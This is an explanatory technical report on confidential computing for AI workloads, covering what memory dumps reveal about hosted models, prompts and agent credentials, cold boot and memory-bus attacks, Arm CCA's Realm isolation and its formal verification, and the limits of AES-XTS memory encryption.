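# Confidential computing for AI workloads: how hardware protects models and data in memory, and where the protection ends

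## What a memory dump exposes, and from whom memory must be protected

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep a program's data secret from the people who own and administer the computer it runs on. It matters most when customers run programs on a cloud provider's machines. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose members include Arm, AMD, Intel, Google and Microsoft, defines it in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as protecting data in use by computing inside a hardware-based, attested trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE runs code in memory that no other software on the machine can read or change, however privileged that software is. "Attested" means that the hardware can sign a statement of which code is running in the TEE, and a remote customer can check that statement.

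Data in use is data that a program is working on, held in memory or in the processor's caches and registers. Data at rest sits on a disk, and data in transit crosses a network. Encrypting either is routine and takes little compute, but the data must be decrypted before a program can work on it, because a processor cannot do useful arithmetic on ordinary ciphertext. For example, a prompt to a hosted chatbot leaves the user's laptop under TLS, the encryption behind the padlock in a web browser. Software on the server decrypts the prompt for the model, and the plain text then sits in main memory alongside the TLS session key. The server also decrypts the model file while loading it from disk, and keeps the disk key in memory for as long as the disk is in use. A memory dump, which is a copy of some or all of a machine's working memory, therefore gives whoever holds it the data and often the keys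 to the disk and the network traffic as well.

### What lies in memory while a model answers

The largest item in a memory dump is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. They have to stay in memory while the model is in service, and for a company that sells access to a private model, they are the main thing worth stealing. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026), a study of the traces that locally run models leave for investigators, reports that prompts and generated output are held in the same process memory as the weights. If nobody logged a prompt, capturing live memory may be the only way to recover it.

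A prompt can remain in memory after the reply has been sent. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested this on the software people use to run open models on their own machines. They put a random marker in each prompt, waited for the reply, and searched the server process's memory for the marker. Each prompt left 13 or 14 plaintext copies. When twelve users took turns on one long-running process, a single dump at the end still held prompts from eleven of them.

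Ordinary programming left this text in memory. The code that parses the request copies the prompt, and the template that formats the conversation copies it again. When a text buffer outgrows its space, the program moves the text to a larger one and leaves the old contents behind. The memory allocator then keeps the freed blocks for reuse without wiping them. A patch that wiped some of these structures cut the recoverable text by 69%, but prompts from eleven of the twelve users remained, the same number as before. Serving software in a data centre may copy prompts in other places, but it also parses requests and reuses memory, and it runs for longer with far more users.

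The key-value (KV) cache holds a less obvious copy of the prompt. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token every attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses to produce later tokens. Recomputing them at every step would be slow, so the server stores them. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that servers almost always store them unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of cache would delay replies too much.

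Luo and colleagues recovered text from the cache's numerical contents. In the first layer, the value vector is the token's input vector x multiplied by a weight matrix, v = xW, so anyone who knows W can sometimes solve for x. Many recent models use matrices with no unique inverse, which usually makes this impossible, but a guessing attack doesn't require solving for x. The attacker runs a private copy of the model, tries a candidate for the next token, and compares the resulting cache entry with the stolen one. The right token gives a far closer match than the others, and the attacker then moves on to the next position. At each position, the attacker has to try at most the whole vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and trying likely tokens first shortens the search considerably.

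Using thresholds tuned on known prompts, Luo and colleagues recovered the text almost perfectly from a single layer of the cache on five models with between one and eight billion parameters. The attack requires the model's weights or closely related ones. It worked less well against a fine-tuned model when the attackers had only the base version, and it failed when they used a different model. This requirement offers little protection against someone who dumps a whole server's memory, because the dump also contains the weights.

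A memory dump can expose more when the workload is an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and keeping notes between steps. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), lists conversation history, the KV cache, searchable stores of past text and service credentials among the things an agent holds. Credentials are the most dangerous to lose, because a thief with an agent's access token can act as the agent on every service that accepts it.

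Criminals already search memory for such tokens. Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described how a group known as TeamPCP planted malware in the vulnerability scanner Trivy in March 2026. On automated build machines, the malware read another process's memory and extracted plaintext tokens that the build service was masking. Days later, the group compromised LiteLLM, a library that routes requests to model providers, and stole API keys for OpenAI and Anthropic models from the environment variables of infected machines.

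### Who can copy it

A processor runs software at several privilege levels. Applications run at the lowest level, and the operating system above them controls which memory each one can reach. On a cloud server, the hypervisor runs above the operating system. It is the host software that creates virtual machines (simulated computers, each with its own operating system) and shares processors and memory among them. The customer controls what happens inside a virtual machine, and the cloud provider controls the hypervisor.

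Whoever runs the higher level can normally read the memory of the lower ones without breaking in. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, states in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a cloud provider can read the memory of its customers' virtual machines without restriction. Reshetova and Bilbao likewise write in the Linux kernel documentation (*Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*) that the host traditionally has "unlimited access to guest data".

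Attackers can also reach memory through hardware devices. Network cards, disk controllers and graphics processors (GPUs) read and write main memory without involving the processor's cores, which is called direct memory access (DMA). A unit called the IOMMU is supposed to limit each device to the addresses assigned to it. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), a survey of attacks on memory, lists weak IOMMU configuration among the common weaknesses that hostile devices exploit. People with physical access to the machine have other ways to reach its memory.

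The table sorts the threats into five attackers, lettered A to E.

| Attacker | Way in | What the attacker can copy from an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| **A.** Privileged host software: the hypervisor or host operating system, or an administrator or intruder who controls it | Normal memory reads at a higher privilege level | The whole memory of every virtual machine, at any moment and as often as wanted |
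| **B.** A device with direct memory access | The device's own transfers to and from main memory | Every address the IOMMU leaves open; all of main memory if the IOMMU is off |
| **C.** Someone who removes or cold-boots the memory modules | A few minutes beside the machine | One snapshot from the moment the power went off, with some wrong bits |
| **D.** Someone who watches or alters the live memory bus | A device between the processor and a memory module | Whatever crosses that connection while the device is in place; the attacker may also change it |
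| **E.** Someone who runs code inside the protected virtual machine, or abuses its interface | A poisoned software package, a hijacked agent, or crafted input from the host | Whatever the compromised program can read, which may be everything in the virtual machine |

Another customer on the same server starts with none of these powers, but can gain those of attacker A by breaking out of a virtual machine into the hypervisor. ANSSI also lists the processor's manufacturer, and anyone able to coerce it, as possible attackers. The table omits the manufacturer because every design in this field depends on trusting it.

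Unlike the other attackers, attacker E already has code running inside the protected environment, where memory isolation does not stop it. TeamPCP's malware is an example, since it ran in the same environment as the secrets it stole. The interface between a protected virtual machine and its host matters because the host supplies much of the machine's input, including disk and network data and sometimes the time of day. Reshetova and Bilbao warn that a misbehaving host can choose these values to weaken the software that relies on them.

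### Cold boot attacks

Concern about attacker C goes back to 2008, when *Lest We Remember*, by Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, showed that memory holds its contents for a short time after the power goes off. DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, stores each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine refreshes it, normally at intervals of milliseconds. Without power the refreshing stops at once, but the charge takes seconds to leak away.

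The team filled the memory of six computers, dating from 1999 to 2007, with a known pattern, stopped the refresh and counted the wrong bits. At normal operating temperatures, the machines took between about 2.5 and 35 seconds to lose all the data. Spraying the chips with an upturned can of compressed-air duster cooled them to about −50 °C. At that temperature, an attacker could cut the power for a minute and still read 99.9% of the bits correctly. One module, removed from its computer and kept in liquid nitrogen for an hour, lost 0.17% of its data.

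Memory keeps its data briefly after power is cut, so an attacker can restart the machine into a small program that saves whatever remains. An attacker can also chill the memory modules, pull them out and read them in another computer, so the original machine cannot wipe them. Encryption keys can be recovered even if some bits are wrong, because many programs store a key alongside values calculated from it. Halderman and colleagues used that redundancy to rebuild nearly any 128-bit AES key within seconds, even with a tenth of the bits gone. They broke several disk encryption products this way, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault.

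Newer memory seems to lose data faster after power is cut. *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, reports that most of the current DDR4 and DDR5 modules the company tested kept usable data for less than ten seconds at room temperature, though one took about two minutes to lose it. The tests provide little evidence about servers, because most servers use error-correcting memory, which the firmware overwrites at start-up, and this spoiled the company's measurements. The overwriting gives some protection against a simple restart, but none against a thief who moves the modules to a machine that skips it.

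### Computing inside a protected boundary

The two main kinds of TEE are enclaves and confidential virtual machines. An enclave, in the usual sense, holds the sensitive part of a single application, so developers generally have to split the program (ANSSI uses the word more loosely, for any such isolated environment). A confidential virtual machine holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so existing software can run in it largely unchanged.

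That convenience comes with a larger trusted computing base than an enclave's, meaning more hardware and software must work correctly for the protection to hold. For an ordinary cloud virtual machine, the trusted computing base includes the processor, the host's firmware and operating system, the hypervisor, and everything the customer installed. A confidential virtual machine removes the host's software from that list. It still includes the processor and its firmware, along with the customer's entire operating system, whereas an enclave might have needed only a few thousand lines of code.

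Most TEEs also encrypt what they keep in main memory, but the processor decrypts it inside the chip to compute on it, then encrypts the result before writing it back. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compute without decrypting anything. The customer encrypts a prompt x, the server carries out a matching computation on the ciphertext, and the customer decrypts the answer to get f(x), the same result the server would have got from x itself. A dump of the server's memory contains the prompt only as ciphertext, and the customer does not have to trust a chip maker to keep the prompt secret.

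Homomorphic encryption and related cryptographic methods are currently too slow for interactive use of large models. Forough and colleagues put the overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, so a reply that now takes two seconds would take between about three minutes and five and a half hours. Homomorphic encryption alone also doesn't prove to the customer that the server ran the right program. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts such proof as a property of TEEs. For interactive use, hardware protection is therefore the practical choice for now, though it requires trusting the manufacturer.

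The Consortium and the vendors disagree about how many of the five attackers the hardware should stop. The Consortium counts attackers A to D as in scope, which covers attacks by host software and "basic" physical attacks: plugged-in devices, extraction of cold memory and monitoring of the bus. Vendors promise less. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, compared the threat models of four commercial designs and found that all of them protect against DMA but differ on cold memory, which Arm leaves to whoever builds the chip. When researchers read protected data with a device on a live memory bus, AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). It announced no fix, on the ground that physical attacks fall outside what its design covers. A buyer of "confidential computing" can reasonably expect a defence against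 A and B, but whether it also defends against C and D depends on the product.

The products arrived over about a decade. Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which creates enclaves, in 2015. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) extended protection to whole virtual machines in 2016, and its 2021 version, SEV-SNP, added protection against a hypervisor that tampers with memory. Also in 2021, Arm introduced its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose confidential virtual machines it calls Realms. NVIDIA extended protection to GPUs, which hold most of a large AI model's weights and KV cache, with the H100 in 2022. Intel's own design for whole virtual machines, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), reached cloud customers in 2023. Arm's design has been the slowest to become available in usable machines. In May 2026, *What is Confidential Computing?* (Mordaunt, 2026), an introduction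 from the Arm software company Linaro, reported that Armv9 chips, the generation CCA requires, were still hard to get.

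## How Arm CCA stops privileged software from reading memory

A hypervisor normally reads a customer's memory by giving the processor an address, and the processor fetches whatever is stored there. With Arm CCA, the processor also checks a table that records where each page of memory belongs. If the hypervisor asks for a page that belongs to a Realm, the processor raises an error and returns no data.

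This is access control, and it would work the same way if the memory were unencrypted. CCA machines also encrypt main memory, but encryption mainly protects against people with physical access to the memory modules. *Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) recounts that AMD's first version of SEV relied on encryption alone, and that a compromised hypervisor could still steal or tamper with a customer's private data.

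### Four worlds

Arm processors had a partial version of this protection before CCA. A feature called TrustZone splits the machine into a Normal world, which runs ordinary software, and a Secure world for services such as key storage. CCA's hardware component, the Realm Management Extension (RME), adds two more worlds:

- Normal world holds the hypervisor, the host operating system and ordinary virtual machines. Arm's manuals also call it "Non-secure".
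- Secure world holds the TrustZone firmware.
- Realm world holds the Realms, along with the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), a small piece of firmware that looks after them.
- Root world holds only the Monitor, the firmware that switches the processor between the other worlds.

Each world has its own physical address space, meaning its own set of memory locations. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), a guide to RME, gives the rules for which world can reach which space:

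| Software running in | Normal memory | Secure memory | Realm memory | Root memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world | Yes | No | No | No |
| Secure world | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Realm world | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Root world | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Worlds are independent of privilege levels. Normal, Secure and Realm world each have a level for applications, one for operating systems and one for hypervisors. A hypervisor in Normal world runs at a higher level than an application in a Realm but can't read the application's memory. TrustZone firmware can't read it either, which matters because the customer usually can't choose that firmware.

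Li and colleagues explain why Arm added a world instead of changing the existing rules. The Arm instruction set grew over decades on the assumption that higher privilege levels control lower ones. Its debug registers, for example, exist partly to let a hypervisor inspect a virtual machine. Redefining every such feature for Realms would have taken an enormous amount of work, with unclear effects on existing software. In a separate world, instructions keep their usual meaning, and software in Normal world can't reach the registers or memory that Realms use.

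Software can switch worlds only by executing an instruction called a Secure Monitor Call, which passes control to the Monitor. The Monitor changes two bits in a control register and then resumes execution in the new world. The worlds share one set of general-purpose registers on each processor core, so the Monitor must also save the old world's values and load the new world's at every switch. If it leaves an old value in a register, the new world can read it.

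A Realm can read and write Normal memory so that it can exchange data with the host. The processor does not run instructions from Normal memory while it is in Realm world, so the host can't run its own code inside a Realm by leaving it in shared memory.

### The Granule Protection Table and Check

In principle, each world could have its own memory chips. In practice, most machines have a single pool of main memory, and the worlds divide it up page by page. The Granule Protection Table records which address space each page belongs to. ("Granule" is Arm's word for a page in this context. It can be 4, 16 or 64 KB, and 4 KB is the size that Li and colleagues use.)

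The table usually has two levels. A top-level entry typically covers one gigabyte and either assigns all of it to one address space or points to a second table. Each entry in the second table describes 16 pages, so a gigabyte of 4 KB pages takes 16,384 entries. Both levels are in Root memory, where only the Monitor can change them.

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor's memory management unit translates into physical ones. The translation also determines which address space the request is for. The Granule Protection Check then compares that space with the one the table lists for that physical address. If they differ, the processor blocks the access and raises a Granule Protection Fault. A hypervisor in Normal world can't bypass the check by selecting the Realm address space, because its page tables have no setting for this and its requests always go to the Normal address space.

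The processor also checks the reads it makes during address translation. These reads fetch entries from page tables, which are also in memory, and the hypervisor controls where some of those tables are. Without these checks, a hypervisor could make the processor read a Realm's private data as a page table. The processor caches recent translations and can cache the check results with them, so most accesses need no new lookup.

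### One page's journey into a Realm and back

Suppose a Realm needs more memory, and the hypervisor has a free 4 KB page at physical address 0x8000. Li and colleagues describe the steps for the 2022 firmware prototype.

The hypervisor first delegates the page, giving it up to Realm world, by sending a request to the RMM through the Monitor. The RMM checks its own record of how every page is used to confirm that this one hasn't already been delegated. It then requests that the Monitor reassign the page. The Monitor confirms that the page is currently in the Normal address space and changes its entry in the Granule Protection Table from Normal to Realm. It must also clear any copies of the page in the processor's caches under the old label, and any stored translations that rely on the old entry.

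The page is now in Realm world, but no Realm is using it. The hypervisor then calls the RMM to assign the page to a particular Realm at a particular address. The RMM checks that the page is free and that the Realm has nothing at that address, then maps the page there.

While the hypervisor is building the Realm, it can have the RMM copy in data from Normal memory, which is how the customer's operating system gets there. The RMM computes a cryptographic hash of that data and its address, and the hash later appears in the Realm's attestation, so the customer can detect a changed operating system. Once the Realm has started, the hypervisor can add memory only at unused addresses and can't choose what the new pages contain.

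Now suppose the hypervisor tries to read the page. It still has the physical address and can set up its own page tables to point there. The processor translates the address to 0x8000 in the Normal space and looks up the page in the Granule Protection Table. The entry marks the page as Realm, so the read fails. The fault goes to either the hypervisor or the Monitor, depending on how the Monitor has set up the processor.

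The hypervisor could also try to read the memory through a device, for example by programming a network card to copy the contents of 0x8000 and send them out. Device requests pass through the System Memory Management Unit (SMMU), Arm's version of the IOMMU, which checks the same table and blocks the copy. In the first version of RME, the SMMU could treat a device as belonging to Normal or Secure world but not to Realm world, so devices could not reach Realm memory at all. A later extension lets a Realm give devices it trusts access to its memory.

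Without such a device, a Realm must do its input and output through memory it shares with the host. Li and colleagues changed about 40 lines of the guest's Linux kernel so that it copied data through a shared buffer. A prompt sent over TLS can safely pass through such a buffer because it stays encrypted until software in the Realm decrypts it into private memory.

The hypervisor can reclaim the page without the Realm's permission. The RMM disconnects the page from the Realm, fills it with zeros, and has the Monitor change the table entry back to Normal. The hypervisor can then read 0x8000 again, but finds only zeros. The hardware check can't protect the old data once the page belongs to Normal world, so the customer relies on the RMM to wipe the page every time.

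If the Realm tries to use the missing page, the access fails and the RMM stops the Realm from running any further. The RMM doesn't let the hypervisor put a different page at the same address without the Realm's permission.

### How the RMM keeps Realms apart

The Granule Protection Table records that a page belongs to Realm world, but not which Realm. If two competing AI companies each run a model in a Realm on the same server, the Granule Protection Check alone would let either company read the other's weights. The RMM prevents this with page tables.

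A virtual machine's memory addresses go through two translations. The operating system inside the virtual machine controls the first, which turns a program's virtual address into what the virtual machine uses as a physical address, called an intermediate physical address by Arm. The second translation turns that into a real physical address. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor controls the second-stage tables, so it can control which memory each virtual machine can access. For Realms, the RMM controls these tables and keeps them in Realm memory, where the hypervisor can't edit them. A Realm can access only the pages listed in its own second-stage table.

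To keep Realms apart, the RMM must never list a private page twice. Write T_R(i) for the physical page that Realm R's table gives for the private address i. The RMM maintains the following rule:

If T_R(i) = h, then page h belongs to the pair (R, i).

Each page belongs to only one pair of Realm and address, so two different Realms can't reach the same page. The rule also stops a hypervisor from making one page appear at two addresses within a single Realm, which could confuse the software inside.

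This rule doesn't apply to the addresses a Realm uses for memory it shares with the host. The RMM divides each Realm's addresses into a protected range, which can contain only Realm pages, and an unprotected range, where the hypervisor controls the mappings. The Realm's operating system can tell from an address alone whether a location is private.

Arm could have recorded each page's owner in the hardware's table instead, but Li and colleagues give two reasons against it. The extra information for every page would have complicated the processor's store of recent address translations. Managing the larger table would also have required either another piece of highly privileged software or a set of complex new instructions. Arm kept the hardware simple and left the separation between Realms to firmware, so that separation depends on the RMM's code being correct.

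### What the hypervisor still controls

The hypervisor still decides when a Realm runs, on which processor core, and with how much memory. It also emulates devices for the Realm and handles its network and disk traffic. This keeps the RMM small, because existing software handles the complicated parts of running virtual machines. Cloud providers also want this arrangement because they have to be able to share out their machines and take them back from customers who stop paying.

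The hypervisor can therefore stop a Realm at any time, by no longer scheduling it or by taking away its memory. CCA guarantees confidentiality and integrity, but not availability. Integrity here means that when a Realm reads a private location, it either gets back what it last stored there or stops running. A provider can shut down a hosted model in the middle of a reply, but it can't use these powers to read the reply or change the weights.

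The hypervisor can also observe much about a Realm while managing it, such as how much memory the Realm uses and when it requests input or output. The page checks do not block these side channels.

### What a Realm has to trust

Arm (2021), in its *CCA Security Model*, uses the term "CCA platform" for all the hardware and firmware that a Realm must trust. Together with the customer's own software, this makes up the trusted computing base:

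- **Hardware.** This includes the processor and the units that check memory accesses, the permanent start-up code, and the protected storage for the chip's secret keys. It also includes debug interfaces and any separate controller that could undermine the protection, such as the one that manages power.
- **The Monitor.** It can read all memory and edit the Granule Protection Table, so a serious flaw in it could expose every world.
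- **The RMM.** A flaw here could expose one Realm to another, or return a page to the hypervisor without wiping it.
- **Everything inside the Realm.** For an AI service this means a whole operating system, the software that serves the model, and all the libraries they use.

The TrustZone firmware and the host's software are both outside the trusted computing base. In the 2022 prototype, the RMM had about 3,500 lines of code, and the parts of the Monitor that matter at runtime had about 800. The software inside the Realm is usually far larger than the two combined.

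### What the 2022 proof covers

Firmware that small can be verified with a mathematical proof. Li and colleagues at Columbia University and Arm proved that an early prototype of the RMM and the Monitor protected the confidentiality and integrity of Realms. They used Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The proof was the first of its kind for a confidential computing architecture and took about 20,600 lines.

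The researchers first described an ideal machine in which every Realm has its own memory and processor registers that nothing else can access. Information can leave a Realm only by a few permitted routes, such as shared memory and the registers it uses to make requests of the host. The researchers then proved that the firmware's code matched a detailed specification, and that a real machine following that specification behaved like the ideal one. Whenever a Realm reads memory or a register, it gets the same value on both machines.

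To know what the proof guarantees, a reader has to trust only the description of the ideal machine, about 200 lines long. If the detailed specification had contained a mistake that let data leak, the second part of the proof would have failed.

The ideal machine lets the hypervisor take away or overwrite a Realm's page as long as the Realm never sees the altered contents. Security proofs of this kind more commonly show that untrusted software has no effect at all on the protected program, but that doesn't work for CCA, because the hypervisor is allowed to take memory away from a Realm.

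The work revealed several bugs in the prototype, some of them serious. When control returned to the hypervisor, neither the RMM nor the Monitor cleared certain registers, which could still hold values from a Realm. Another bug let the hypervisor prepare two pages for the same address in a Realm and have the RMM swap one for the other, changing the Realm's data without the Realm detecting it. The Granule Protection Check could not have stopped either attack, because the first involved data in registers rather than memory, and both pages in the second properly belonged to Realm world. Arm's developers confirmed the bugs and used the findings to improve the firmware.

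The proof depends on the hardware behaving as Arm specifies, the compiler following Arm's rules for how functions use registers, and the attacker having no physical access to the machine. It does not cover side channels or deliberately induced hardware faults. It also excludes about 600 lines of start-up code and the cryptographic library that the RMM uses for attestation.

The 2022 proof also covers only one version of the RMM. Arm has since added functions to the RMM, including setting up the SMMU for devices assigned to Realms. A cloud provider that runs a newer or modified RMM can't rely on the proof unless someone has extended it to cover the changes. The proof is still good evidence that the design is sound and that firmware of this kind is simple enough to verify.

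### How AMD and Intel do it

AMD and Intel also use access control, but they divide the work differently. AMD's SEV-SNP leaves the second-stage page tables with the hypervisor, and the processor checks accesses against a separate "reverse map table" that tracks who owns each page. This is close to the design that Arm rejected. Intel's TDX is more like CCA. A trusted software module runs in a special processor mode and manages the page tables of protected virtual machines, and the hypervisor has to request changes from it. Li and colleagues argue that both AMD's and Intel's designs depend on complex, unverified microcode and firmware that is hard to update. This isn't a neutral comparison, because three of the paper's seven authors worked for Arm. CCA also depends heavily on firmware, but its advantage in 2022 was that a prototype of that firmware had been verified.

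### Can customers use it yet?

RME is an optional extension, so even a recent Arm processor may not be able to run Realms. Microsoft's Cobalt 200, a 132-core server processor, has the necessary hardware. Bilgin and Stemen (2025) state in *Announcing Cobalt 200* that it implements CCA and can isolate a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor and host operating system. By November 2025, when they wrote, the first production servers were running in Microsoft's data centres.

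Customers can now rent virtual machines on these chips. Microsoft (2026) opened an early preview at its Build conference. *How Arm Neoverse CSS-based Microsoft Cobalt 200 virtual machines accelerate cloud* (Nori, 2026) describes three families of machines available in November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Arm-Based Cobalt 200 Virtual Machines Reach 14 Regions* (2026), they were offered in 14 regions by then.

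It is less clear whether customers can rent a Realm. Besides having the right chip, the provider has to install an RMM and adapt its hypervisor to work with it. Li and colleagues needed about 3,000 lines of changes to KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux.

Microsoft's other recent announcements on confidential computing don't settle the matter. *Shrinking the trusted computing base for sensitive cloud workloads* (2026) sets out plans for small confidential virtual machines inside a customer's larger one, but these use AMD's SEV-SNP. *Confidential AI at rack scale* (2026) presents a preview built on NVIDIA's Vera processors and Rubin GPUs, in which the customer gets the whole physical machine and has to trust the host operating system. A Realm is designed to avoid the need for that trust. Anyone who needs a confidential virtual machine today would be safer planning around AMD or Intel hardware.

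The hardware shortage has also affected research. Li and colleagues had no CCA chip, so they used two substitutes. One was Arm's Fast Model, a simulator that reproduces the processor's behavior but not its timing, so it could not measure performance. They used it to show that the software worked, but it was too slow for realistic programs.

To measure performance, the team adapted the firmware to a development board with an older Arm processor, which had neither Realm world nor a Granule Protection Table. On this board, a simple call from a virtual machine to the hypervisor and back took 1,865 nanoseconds with the CCA software and 362 without it, because each trip had to pass through the RMM and the Monitor. Most applications make such calls rarely enough that they slowed by less than 8%. The database MongoDB slowed the most, by 18%. Li and colleagues expected real CCA hardware to do better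 on programs with heavy input and output.

OpenCCA, a more recent research platform, also runs the CCA software on a board that lacks the CCA hardware. Such boards are useful for testing firmware and estimating performance overhead, but without a Granule Protection Table they can't stop a hypervisor from reading a Realm's memory. Researchers therefore can't use them to test whether a real chip checks every memory access it should, and the simulator only shows how the chip is supposed to behave.

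## What memory encryption guarantees, and what it leaves out

The Granule Protection Check can't stop someone who unplugs the memory modules (attacker C) or fits a device between a module and the processor (attacker D), because neither needs to access memory through the processor. Encryption is the defence against both. The encryption unit is in the memory controller, so the modules and the wires leading to them carry only ciphertext, while the processor's caches and registers hold unencrypted data.

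This is enough to protect the data on a stolen memory module. It does much less against attacker D, because most current server designs let an observer of the memory bus recognise repeated data, and they also accept old data that an attacker has put back.

### Five separate properties

Vendors often describe memory simply as "encrypted", but the word can cover up to five properties:

| Property | Meaning | Effect on C (removed or cold-booted modules) | Effect on D (a device on the live bus) |
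|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Nobody can recover the data from the ciphertext without the key | Makes a stolen module unreadable | Prevents direct reading of the traffic |
| Dependence on address | The same data has a different ciphertext at each address | Hides which parts of a snapshot are equal | Hides equal data at different addresses; a block moved elsewhere decrypts to junk |
| New key at each boot | Ciphertext from before a restart is useless afterwards | Stops the attacker from restarting the machine to read leftover data | Makes recordings from an earlier boot useless |
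| Freshness over time | An attacker can't put old contents back unnoticed | Irrelevant to a single snapshot | Stops the replay of old data |
| Integrity | The processor notices if anyone else has changed the contents | Irrelevant to a thief who only reads | Detects altered data |

Without a new key at each boot, the processor would decrypt the leftover data for whatever program a cold-boot attacker started.

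Integrity usually relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short check value that the processor computes from the data and a secret key, then stores with the data. If an attacker changes the data, the MAC no longer matches. But an old block still matches its old MAC, so the MAC alone doesn't reveal that an attacker has restored both. To detect this, the processor has to track something that changes with every write, such as a counter, and protect that record from the attacker. If the processor also uses the counter in the encryption, the same data produces different ciphertext each time it is written.

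Arm's documents use "freshness" more loosely. "Location freshness" means that encryption depends on the address, "boot freshness" means that each boot uses a new key, and "temporal freshness" means that encryption varies over time.

Memory integrity also helps defend against software attacks. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which may belong to someone else. Access checks don't stop the attack because the program never accesses those neighbouring rows. Arm warns in its Security Model that Realms and the RMM may be exposed to such corruption on machines without memory integrity.

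### AES-XTS, step by step

AES-XTS is the usual way to encrypt main memory. Intel's memory controllers use it with 128-bit or 256-bit keys, according to *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023). AMD's server processors use either AES-XTS or XEX, the scheme AES-XTS is based on.

AES is a cipher that turns 16 bytes into 16 other bytes under a secret key. AES-XTS combines it with a value called a tweak, which depends on the address:

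C = E_K1(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Here P is a 16-byte block of data, C is its ciphertext, and E_K1 is AES encryption under the key K1. The symbol ⊕ means exclusive or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. T is the tweak. The processor derives it by encrypting the address under a second key, K2, with a further fixed step that gives each neighbouring block a tweak of its own. To decrypt, the processor reverses the operation:

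P = D_K1(C ⊕ T) ⊕ T

Suppose a program stores the same 16-byte value P four times: twice at address 0x8000, once at 0x9000, and once more at 0x8000 after a restart. The ciphertexts in this table are invented and shortened.

| Write | Address | Keys | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0x8000 | First boot | 7c41…e1 |
| 2 | 0x8000 | First boot | 7c41…e1 |
| 3 | 0x9000 | First boot | 42d8…0b |
| 4 | 0x8000 | Second boot | d903…56 |

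The first two ciphertexts match because the data, the tweak and the keys are all the same. At 0x9000 the tweak is different, and after the restart both keys are different. Cryptographers call encryption deterministic when the same inputs always give the same ciphertext, as happens here within one boot.

Someone watching the bus learns that the program wrote the same value to 0x8000 twice, but not what the value was or that the other two writes also contained it. A single snapshot doesn't reveal the repetition, because it contains only one ciphertext for each address.

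Matching ciphertexts reveal more when a block has only a few possible values. Suppose the block at 0x8000 records whether the current user is an administrator. The observer needs to learn only once which ciphertext means "yes" and which means "no", perhaps by logging in with an ordinary account and watching what the program writes. They can then read the block whenever it changes, without the key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) names deterministic encryption as a major root cause of two practical attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both of which use a device on the memory bus.

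If memory encryption doesn't guarantee freshness, an attacker who can write to memory can restore old data. Suppose a block holds "yes" because a user is an administrator, and the program later changes it to "no". An attacker who saved the ciphertext for "yes" can write it back to the same address. The processor decrypts it to "yes" and reports no error, so the user is an administrator again.

Making up new data is harder. If an attacker flips one bit of AES-XTS ciphertext, the whole 16-byte block decrypts to unpredictable junk. This can crash a program or make it misbehave, but the attacker can't choose the result. Counter mode lacks this property because the processor XORs the data with a pseudorandom string, so flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the data. However, AES-XTS doesn't detect the change. *YAVIN* (2026), a proposal for secure computing inside memory chips,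 describes AES-XTS as providing confidentiality but no integrity, freshness or replay protection.

### What Arm requires

Arm's Security Model states the minimum for a CCA machine: "World unique encryption with boot freshness and location freshness is provided." This minimum applies to deployments whose owners treat physical attacks on the host as out of scope. It includes the first three properties in the table, but not integrity or freshness over time.

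Arm (2021) gives hardware designers more detail in its *Realm Management Extension (RME) System Architecture*, which it last revised in December 2025. Memory that belongs to Secure, Realm or Root world must have:

- a separate encryption context, such as a key or tweak, for each world's address space;
- a different address tweak for each encryption block, for example every 128 bits;
- a form of encryption that spreads any change over the whole block, unless the chip also provides cryptographic integrity;
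- a separate context for each Realm, on chips with an optional feature called Memory Encryption Contexts.

AES-XTS with separate keys for each world would satisfy the first three requirements. Normal memory has no such requirement. Designers can add integrity and freshness over time if the threat model requires them.

The December 2025 revision still refers designers to the Security Model, whose version 1.0 dates from 2021, and keeps the same baseline. A 2023 revision added the requirements for Memory Encryption Contexts. The current text also applies the encryption rule to memory attached through Compute Express Link (CXL), a connection that lets a server use memory on separate devices.

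Arm requires memory encryption even though the baseline assumes no physical attacks. Arm (2022) explained in a slide presentation that Realms depend on access faults for isolation, and that encryption is "mainly for reboot attacks". An attacker may be able to restart a machine without physical access, and the new key then makes the old memory contents unreadable. The same encryption would also hinder someone who removed the memory modules.

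Arm sets a higher standard for some of its own firmware. The Monitor's code must run entirely from on-chip memory, where attackers C and D can't reach it. The Granule Protection Table is too large for that, so it stays in main memory with hardware error detection as well as encryption. Any other Monitor data that affects security must either stay on the chip or have extra integrity protection, such as a hash stored on the chip.

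The RMM is expected to keep its code and data in main memory, and needs only as much protection there as the best-protected Realm. On a chip that provides only the baseline protection, an attacker with access to the memory bus could therefore try to replay the RMM's records as well as a Realm's contents.

### A separate context for each Realm

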